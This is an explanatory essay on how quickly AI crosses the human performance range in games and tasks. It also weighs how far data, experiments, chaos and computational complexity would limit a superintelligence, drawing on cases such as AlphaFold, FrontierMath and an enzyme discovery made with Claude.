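Most of these dates are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) begins with a 1957 program rated at about 800, but that rating comes from a graph whose author gave no source. The end date is firmer. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, higher than any person had reached by 2020. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show it was the stronger player overall.

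AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* cites a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley before he withdrew because of illness. Tinsley was much better than his closest human rival, so Chinook may have passed every other human player some years earlier.

How fast AI seems to cross the human range can depend on the start date. As Alexander recalled, no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game by September 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, by four games to one. He had once used those six months as evidence that the human range is narrow. But Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) measures from when programs could beat beginners, which they could do by 1987, so the same victory comes near the end of a thirty-year crossing.

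AI may not have crossed the whole human range in StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) tracks progress only up to a high professional level, below that of a champion. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly accepts the complaint that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals because it could control the game faster and more accurately than a person.

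The fast crossing in image recognition has the weakest human comparison. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five people who tried the test informally got a median of 81 per cent right, with five guesses allowed for each picture. A program got about 85 per cent right in 2012. The top of the human range is one trained person's score of about 95 per cent, which a program narrowly beat in 2015. Nobody competes seriously at this task, so a talented person with years of practice might have scored higher and widened the human range.

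Medical diagnosis shows how hard it can be to say when AI begins or finishes crossing the human range. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists at detecting diabetic damage to the back of the eye. The specialists caught 82 per cent of cases on average and correctly cleared 95 per cent of healthy eyes. A 1996 program already caught more cases, 88 per cent, but cleared only 84 per cent of healthy eyes. By 2016 a Google program caught 97.5 per cent of cases but still cleared slightly fewer healthy eyes than the specialists' average, at 93.4 per cent. Johnson estimates that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, though her dates are twenty years apart.

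### Time below the range and time within it

If human performance falls in a narrow band far above the simplest possible performance, machines should spend most of their time below beginner level and then pass through the human range quickly. Programs tested on photographs fit this pattern, with more than 14 years below beginner level and 3 years within the human range. Chess and draughts programs instead played at about beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, and then took decades to reach the top of the human range.

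Alexander offered an explanation for the board games. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the blocks. It works, but extremely slowly, even on a powerful computer. People may play chess similarly, using brains that evolved for other purposes. A mouse can't play at all, and the worst human players are close to the worst possible, so a program has almost no levels of play to pass through before it reaches the human range.

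If this explanation is right, the human range should be narrow for tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander saw a counterexample in driving, which relies heavily on recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. He suspected that the cars were superhuman at judging distances and reacting quickly but worse than people at coping with ice or animals on the road, so their overall performance averaged out within the human range.

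He still found it surprising that such averages fell within the human range so often. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody races a computer at compiling a spreadsheet. This is a serious problem for any list of how long machines took to cross the human range, because tasks where they crossed it almost at once are unlikely to have attracted a contest or a rating system. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its best-documented cases are board games and that it had not properly investigated arithmetic.

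By July 2020 the best chess program was rated 3,558, 676 points above the highest human rating on record. That lead is about a third of the human range from beginner to champion, which covers about 2,080 points. Programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and 47 points a year afterwards. Machine and human ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison is approximate, but nothing in it suggests that the human champion was near a natural limit. In draughts, by contrast, perfect play always secures at least a draw, which leaves little room to improve on the best human players.

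### What crossing times can show

The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast progress is. The pace of progress depends on how much computing power, money and research go into the task. A long crossing could therefore mean that the range is wide or that the task received little of these resources.

Chess programs benefited from much faster computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the top-rated program of 1984 had a rating of 1,631 and ran on a 4-megahertz processor. By the paper's reckoning, the program that surpassed human players in 2005 ran at 1,200 megahertz, 300 times the clock speed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of one leading program and found that faster hardware accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of about a decade's improvement, and better algorithms for the rest.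 If computers had stopped improving in 1984, programs would have taken longer to beat the champion, but the gap in skill between a beginner and the champion would have been the same.

The records are evidence against the idea that AI generally passes from poor to outstanding human performance in days. They don't rule out a fast crossing by AI that does its own research, because the programs in the table didn't improve themselves that way. Comparing the time spent below the human range with the time spent inside it gives better evidence about relative width than the number of years inside it alone. Even that comparison can mislead if one period had far more computing power or many more researchers.

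### Language models and FrontierMath

In 2025 a critic wrote that the claim of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He put the distance at less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. When readers asked whether he was also withdrawing his claim about the vast space above Einstein, he said he had been wrong only about the time.

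The original diagram had several defences in the discussion that followed. One was that a few years is still short compared with the decades that came before. That is true, but Yudkowsky had talked about weeks or hours in his debate with Hanson, and a society has much more time to respond to a change that takes five years than to one that takes weeks.

Another defence was that progress slows once models seem roughly human because of how companies train them, not because geniuses are far from everyone else. Text by ordinary people is plentiful, so a language model soon learns to imitate it, but text that would teach it to reason like a genius is scarce. Critics answered that progress hadn't slowed. Measures such as the time horizon had kept rising smoothly, if anything faster, after developers stopped relying mainly on imitation.

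Others doubted that the models had entered the human range at all. Current models know far more than any person but need many more examples to learn something new, so their knowledge may be making up for mediocre intelligence. In that case, their slow progress is weak evidence of how quickly a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would move from village idiot to Einstein. This reply defends the claim that the human range is narrow by ranking minds on how efficiently they learn, as Chollet does, instead of on skill. It also makes the claim harder to test, since doing a professional's job would no longer be enough to count as human-level.

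Because their abilities are so uneven, language models do not enter the human range on a single date. It makes more sense to date the crossing for each task separately, and recent progress in mathematics has been very fast. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives the score as 98 per cent.

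Epoch AI published the corrected set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The launch score and Astra's are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that solved 5 per cent of the set would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

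An average adult would presumably solve none of the Tier 4 problems, so Tier 4 covers only the top of the human range in mathematics and perhaps some levels above it. These scores therefore don't show how long AI took to cross the whole range.

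## What has to be learned from data and experiments

The fourth premise of the single-scale argument is that more intelligence yields correspondingly more achievement in any domain. But achievement in science also depends on evidence, and scientists who lack it have to gather it. A superintelligence would escape this limit only if it could work out a great deal from very little data or collect new data very quickly.

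### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a bold claim about how little data would be enough in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, Earth's average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a sequence timed to reach Earth. They stop after six weeks, having delivered about 4.2 million bits that form a kind of picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then physicists have a fairly good theory of the universe the pictures come from. The senders are slow, rather stupid aliens, and humanity eventually outwits them in three days of the aliens' time.

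Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might need only one frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass. A later summary of the story, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the weaker claim that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could get something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

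In the story, Yudkowsky points out that each additional bit of data can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, which limits what anyone can deduce. He adds that repeated information doesn't count, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Without these conditions, the limit wouldn't seem very restrictive, since three frames from a basic webcam hold about 22 million bits before compression, far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity.

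In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal built a detailed reply on those two conditions. In a pitch-dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly more informative than an old Game Boy camera. Yudkowsky and titotal therefore agree that there is a limit, but they disagree about how much one can learn about gravity from a video of an apple.

### What the frames leave open

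titotal grants that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its middle move further than those near its edge, while some disappear on one side and others appear on the opposite side. An AI could infer from this that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame it could begin to study acceleration.

Suppose the frames are a tenth of a second apart and the apple starts from rest in the first. It has fallen 4.9 centimetres by the second frame and 19.6 by the third, which implies an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. But any three positions will fit some constant acceleration, so it takes a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. If it is, the apple will have fallen 44.1 centimetres by then. After that, additional frames quickly become less informative, and titotal asks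 what the 21st could add to the first 20.

The AI can know how the apple falls without knowing why. titotal offers several explanations that fit the video equally well. The camera may be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground may exert a constant force on everything, or objects may accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation, that masses attract one another, requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so an AI that prefers simple explanations has no reason to rank it first.

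The gravitational attraction between two apples is too weak to see in a video, so footage of them falling side by side without visibly approaching each other might even seem to count against Newton. By his law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal gives about a tenth of that distance, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed a very sensitive balance, balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

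The exact form of the law of gravity is even harder to see. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so it differs by about three parts in ten million between the top and bottom of a one-metre fall. Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are less than one part in a billion.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that an image contains more than a falling object. Drops of water on the apple bend light, and an ideal reasoner might infer electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from electromagnetism. An inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. These are good reasons to consider the right laws, but they don't show that those laws hold wherever the video came from. titotal's pictures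 of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, and neither program included Newton's gravity or Einstein's, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong.

titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky wrote. In titotal's reading, the AI gives Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after a frame of the apple and a frame of grass. Yudkowsky said only that the AI would be considering general relativity. But the ideal reasoner he had in mind, like AIXI, gives every computable hypothesis some probability before it sees anything, and it too needs data to find out which is true. If any probability above zero counts as consideration, the AI is considering general relativity before the apple falls. titotal suggests a more useful standard, which is whether the AI could achieve anything with what it had learned.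 It couldn't achieve much if general relativity were one of a million theories that fitted the video about equally well.

### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907, when he realised that a man in free fall would not feel his own weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, which says that an observer measuring only within a small region can't tell gravity from acceleration. For the same reason, a video of an apple can't rule out titotal's accelerating spaceship. Ruling it out requires comparing distant places. Apples dropped in London and in New Zealand fall in nearly opposite directions, which no single spaceship could explain.

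Einstein had a lot of earlier work to draw on. In 1889 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös found that gravity accelerates different materials equally to within one part in 20 million. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity grew out of the theory of electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell had based on decades of experiments with magnets and currents. In 1908 Hermann Minkowski recast special relativity as the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime.

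Einstein needed a geometry of curved spaces for his theory of gravity. Bernhard Riemann had developed one by 1854, and two Italian mathematicians later turned it into a practical method of calculation. In 1912 Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, introduced him to this work. The equations Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 were wrong. Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, had tested them on the orbit of Mercury.

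That orbit slowly turns, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that it turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. His evidence included records, dating back to 1697, of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree) a century, the figure titotal quotes, and later astronomers raised it to about 43. The 1913 equations gave only 18, but in November 1915 Einstein found that his new equations gave 43. The mathematician David Hilbert, who was exchanging letters with him, arrived at nearly the same equations that month.

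Le Verrier had dealt with a similar discrepancy before. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on the first night they looked. He also attributed Mercury's discrepancy to an unknown planet, this time near the Sun, but astronomers searched for it for decades without success. His reasoning was equally sensible both times, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to learn that a new planet explained Uranus's motion but not Mercury's.

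Einstein's theory also had a rival. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and made everything fall at the same rate. It gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, but some astronomers thought that dust near the Sun might explain the discrepancy. Nordström's theory predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would not bend, while Einstein's predicted that it would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 and measured roughly 1.6 arcseconds at one site and 2.0 at another. A German expedition had set out to measure the bending in 1914, when Einstein's prediction was still only half the correct value, but war stopped it.

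Thought alone cannot rule out some rivals to general relativity. In 1961, Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory with an adjustable number. If that number is large enough, the theory's predictions come as close to Einstein's as one likes. Physicists can only restrict the number by measuring more precisely. In 2003, radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft agreed with general relativity to within a few parts in 100,000.

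This history gives Yudkowsky some support. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than 50 years, and Riemann's geometry had been in print since 1868. A much better mind might have combined them with special relativity in days, whereas Einstein took eight years. But that would have saved only those eight years, after two centuries of observation.

### Finding one hypothesis among 1,024

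Intelligence can shorten part of the research process, but not all of it. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true, and that each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who tests the hypotheses one at a time needs about 512 months on average, or nearly 43 years. A cleverer researcher designs each experiment so that half of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes" and the other half "no". Each answer then rules out half of them, and only one remains after ten months.

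Suppose a researcher must find which of 1,024 equally likely explanations is correct, using month-long experiments that each give a yes-or-no answer. Testing one explanation at a time takes about 512 months on average. Designing each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations takes ten months, which is about 51 times as fast. Greater intelligence can't reduce that average if the experiments run one at a time, because each answer provides at most one bit of information. If each experiment gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, even an ideal researcher needs about 19 months on average to be nearly certain.

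The example supplies the hypotheses in advance, so it leaves out an important use of intelligence, which is thinking of new ones. Einstein thought of a hypothesis that nobody else had. If the true hypothesis isn't among the 1,024, no amount of testing them will find it. Experiments that split the possibilities in half can also be hard to invent, and sometimes nobody can build them.

Running experiments in parallel shortens the search. The hypotheses can be numbered from 0 to 1,023 using ten binary digits. One experiment tests whether the true hypothesis has a 1 as its first digit, another tests the second digit, and so on. No experiment depends on another's result, so ten laboratories can finish in a month. Testing one hypothesis per experiment would take 1,023 parallel experiments to guarantee an answer in the same time. Intelligence greatly reduces the equipment needed, but finishing in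 a month still requires ten laboratories.

Richer measurements also shorten the work. An instrument that can distinguish 32 outcomes can give as much information as five yes-or-no experiments, so two months would be enough. Existing data may also contain information that nobody has used. If a careful reading of old results rules out all but 16 hypotheses, only four months of yes-or-no experiments remain.

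Simulation can show what each hypothesis predicts. Comparing the predictions may reveal that two hypotheses disagree about something already measured, or show which experiment would best distinguish between them. Simulation can't show which hypothesis is true, because a simulated world follows whatever laws the programmer gives it.

These methods shorten the total time, but each experiment still takes a month. In a simulation study from *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), even an ideal searcher needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

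### Kelly's attack on "thinkism"

In an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that no intelligence could discover how the body works by reading all the existing scientific literature and contemplating it. Biologists need new experiments, many of which can go no faster than a cell's metabolism. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to deliver instant results.

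Kelly's remark about colliders is too strong. In 1928 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that turned out to imply that antimatter exists, and in 1932 Carl Anderson found antimatter particles among cosmic rays, without a collider. The Higgs boson fits Kelly's argument better. Theorists predicted it in 1964, and physicists at CERN detected it with a collider in 2012. Smarter theorists might have predicted it earlier, but they would still have needed an experiment to detect it.

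The scientific literature also contains connections that no one has noticed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, read papers on how fish oil affects blood and papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that makes fingers go cold and numb. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Fish oil seemed to counteract the abnormalities that doctors had found in the blood of Raynaud's patients, so Swanson suggested it as a treatment. A small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. Swanson found the idea by reading, as Kelly's opponents would expect, but doctors still needed a trial to find out whether it worked.

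Yudkowsky's story, written years before Kelly's essay, contains a more general reply. People who hear that deduction has a limit tend to assume that the limit is close to what they are used to. A supernova's power is also limited, he wrote, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. Kelly therefore has to show that little more can be learned from the existing data in a particular field. He asserts this about ageing without giving an estimate, and an estimate would be difficult to make because nobody knows what a better reader would find in the data.

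He gives two arguments against relying on simulation. A model can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check it against reality, which takes as long as the real process does. He adds that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. That may well be true, but a useful model can leave out nearly everything. Astronomers treat planets as little more than moving points and can calculate in seconds when an eclipse will happen centuries from now. Biologists often don't know which details of a cell they can safely leave out, and they need experiments to learn this.

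Researchers can also save time by experimenting on short-lived animals. A drug that slows ageing might take decades to test in people, but the small worm that biologists often use to study ageing lives for about three weeks. Results in worms may not carry over to people, so the drug would still need a slow human trial, even if a superintelligence were far better at choosing which drugs to test.

### AlphaFold and the protein archive

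AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can replace some slow laboratory work, but only because laboratories have already done so much of it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. In a 2020 contest where the organisers kept the measured shapes secret until the predictions were in, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

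AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. It also relied on large collections of protein sequences from many species, because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together during evolution. In 1971, the same program would have had almost nothing to train on. Even now, its predictions tend to be worse for proteins with few known relatives.

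But AlphaFold got far more out of the archive than biologists had. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the original training data. AlphaFold makes these predictions without simulating how each molecule folds, so Kelly's point about the slowness of complete simulations doesn't apply here. The predictions vary in reliability, and a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything about what it does in a living cell, so biologists still test the important predictions.

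Faster computing doesn't remove the need for these tests. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude, in just under four weeks, sped up more than 30 models for predicting and designing biological molecules by about four times on average. At the same time, Anthropic announced a protein design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. If designing a protein takes a day of computing and testing it takes 30 days, making the computing four times faster cuts the total from 31 days to 30.25. Testing 5,000 designs side by side helps much more, though each test still takes just as long.

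### Mathematics without a laboratory

Kelly's objection is weak in mathematics, because a proof needs no experiment and a computer can check it. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026. One is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It constructs a solution, for a fluid under an outside force, that breaks down after a finite time. The list also includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, and hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs.

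Some of these results are better established than others. AI systems have written many of the proofs, including that of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. A Lean check is very strong evidence that the logic is right, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Genewein and colleagues describe two other results only as "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve.

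In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced the 722 manuscripts it published in October 2026. It warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). People have to read those results carefully before anyone can rely on them. If each manuscript took an expert a month, one expert would need about 60 years to check all 722. Much of this work is unnecessary when a person or program has translated the proof into Lean, which can check it automatically.

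Mathematics is the best case for the fourth premise, at least as far as data are concerned, because a mind that thinks a hundred times faster doesn't have to wait for cells to grow when it works in mathematics. Some mathematical problems may still be out of reach because they require too much computation.

### Claude's enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

A discovery in biology can begin with existing data and then depend on laboratory experiments. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI found an unknown system of genes. The discovery of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, also began when someone noticed unusual repeats in DNA.

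The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or more than two years for a single copy. The copies found over 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look.

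One copy of Claude noticed a row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long, in viruses that infect bacteria. The row was beside genes for a reverse transcriptase and a protein of unknown function. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so Anthropic claimed only the wider system as new.

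The next step also used old data. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, other researchers had published an experiment in 2022 that recorded the RNA produced while a virus infected bacteria, but they hadn't studied this system. Anthropic's scientists reexamined the data and found that the repeats produced many small pieces of RNA. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* in their own laboratory and saw small pieces of RNA again.

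Nobody has yet established what the RNA does, and Anthropic's scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, called the results interesting but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Further searches of existing sequences may suggest what the system does, but only experiments can confirm it.

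Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". His group had worked on the system for four years. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic maintains that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

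The case is good evidence that AI can search a huge database much faster than people can, but it doesn't show how much sooner anyone will understand the system. Four years is about 1,700 times as long as 21 hours, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster Claude was than the Copenhagen group, because the four years cover a whole research project and the 21 hours cover only the search. The 21 hours leave out the laboratory work and the months since Anthropic formed its team in the spring. The Copenhagen group also used Claude, so this isn't a comparison between people and AI. If Claude did benefit from what the group had shared, some of the four years should count toward Anthropic's time too.

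Mathematicians have made similar complaints about one of OpenAI's results, according to Scripps News. Checking a proof by computer can show that it is correct, but not whether the idea behind it was new.

### The Einstein test

In 2025 researchers proposed the "Einstein test" as a way to find out whether an AI can have an original idea. The AI gets only the data available before a major discovery and must reach the same insight or a formally equivalent one. The researchers argue that an AI that passes would at least match the best intellectual achievements of the past, and so might be able to surpass them.

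The test is hard to run fairly. Today's leading language models were trained on many explanations of relativity, and instructing them to ignore these doesn't work. Developers would have to train a new model on text written before 1915, and there is far less of that than of modern text. A single footnote or editor's preface added later could reveal the answer. The choice of which evidence to give the model can also be a hint. Someone who puts Mercury's orbit at the top of a short list of puzzles has already done part of Einstein's work, because in 1914 it was one unexplained observation among many.

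A machine that passed would have extracted a great idea from data people already had, which would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people leave much of their data unused. But the test covers only discoveries for which the available evidence was sufficient, so it can't show how the machine would do when the decisive measurement hasn't been made yet. An AI that reached general relativity in 1914 would still have needed an eclipse to test its prediction about starlight.

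In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran a smaller experiment of this kind in materials science. They trained a simple language model on the abstracts of scientific papers, and it learned only which words appear in similar contexts. They used it to rank materials by how closely their names were associated with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They then repeated this with models trained only on abstracts published before a chosen year, and checked the rankings against later papers.

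The 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics were, on average, about eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. So the older papers contained useful clues that people hadn't followed up. But success was judged by whether scientists went on to study a material, not by how well it worked, so the model may partly have predicted what researchers would think of next. Someone still had to make a sample and heat it to find out how well a material turns heat into electricity.

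## Problems that stay hard for any mind

Some problems would stay hard for a superintelligence even with all the data it needed. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that apply to any mind.

| Kind of limit | An example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending a signal faster than light, or erasing information without using energy |
| Real time | Getting the result of a year-long experiment today, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it |
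| Handling matter | Building things instantly, or making every arrangement of matter that logic allows |
| Ignorance | Perfect prediction or control from imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Solving every case of certain problems with a practical amount of computing |
| Logic | A program that can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop |

They warn that these limits rarely settle whether AI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. For example, by a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts could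 support thousands of times as many operations. This limit is so far above the brain's performance that we can't infer from it whether AI could cure ageing.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Some limits on prediction are much closer to current human ability. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an article for AI Impacts, argues that every measurement has some error, and that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system is useful only for a short time. This is its reply to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and the position of every particle.

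If errors double every T days, they grow like this:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/T)

A forecast is useful until its error grows larger than we can tolerate. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, and that we can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one. The forecast is then useful for about 10 days, which is roughly when Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become worse than a guess from the local climate record. Each time we made the initial measurements a million times more accurate, we would gain only about 30 days, because a million is about 20 doublings.

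The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small whirls of air grow much faster than errors in large storms. For this reason Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, suggested in 1969 that detailed forecasts might never reach beyond a few weeks, however much measurements improved.

AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives a simpler example. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Nobody can position a ball to within less than an atom's width at launch, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict where it will go after the 12th bounce.

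The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable. A meteorologist can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but she knows roughly how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might be better than us at finding such patterns, though in some systems the averages themselves change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. The evidence for this is weaker, and they say nobody yet knows whether chaotic or orderly behaviour is more typical of the brain as a whole. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave in either way. Manipulation may not need such predictions, since a fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't have to know which of them will reply.

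### Steering what nobody can predict

A common reply to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out successful human planning. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that people live in a chaotic world too, and still make plans that work. The argument therefore works only if people have already found nearly all the regularity there is to find. That may be close to true of ten-day weather forecasts, but it would be very hard to show for science or strategy in general.

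An intelligent agent can also act on a system instead of just watching it. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. In a real game of pinball, the player has flippers, so she only has to predict the ball's path until it next reaches one. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* states the general rule that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts.

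Another method is to shield something from the chaos. For example, a farmer who can't predict next month's hail can grow tomatoes in a greenhouse. People can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on the chaos, and a reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested asking an AI for such plans.

Control can make up for poor prediction, but only for an agent that has power over the system or can get it, and that takes more than intelligence. The experimenter can steady the pendulum because she controls what it hangs from. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would control the unstable parts of the weather and predict the rest, but 70 years later nobody can steer a hurricane. A small push in the right place might be enough, but finding that place requires the forecast that chaos rules out. Covering a country's farmland with greenhouses would protect crops without a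 forecast, but it would take a great deal of glass, money and time.

### Problems that grow exponentially

Some problems need no measurements but take too much computing. One of the most studied is 3-SAT. Suppose a host is planning a party under rules such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cal stays at home". Each rule has at most three parts, and at least one part must be true. The problem is to find out whether any guest list satisfies all the rules. There are 2^n possible lists for n guests, so each extra guest doubles the work of checking them all.

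A machine that is a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more guests in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A better method helps far more. Until October 2026 the best known methods for 3-SAT took roughly 1.31^n steps:

| Steps needed | Time for 100 guests at a billion steps a second | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster | Extra guests the faster machine can handle |
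|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years | 10 |
| 1.31^n | 9 minutes | half a second | 26 |

Greater intelligence could therefore help much more than extra speed, if a better method exists. For 3-SAT and thousands of related problems, most computer scientists believe that no method works quickly on every case. This conjecture, that P is not equal to NP, remains unproven.

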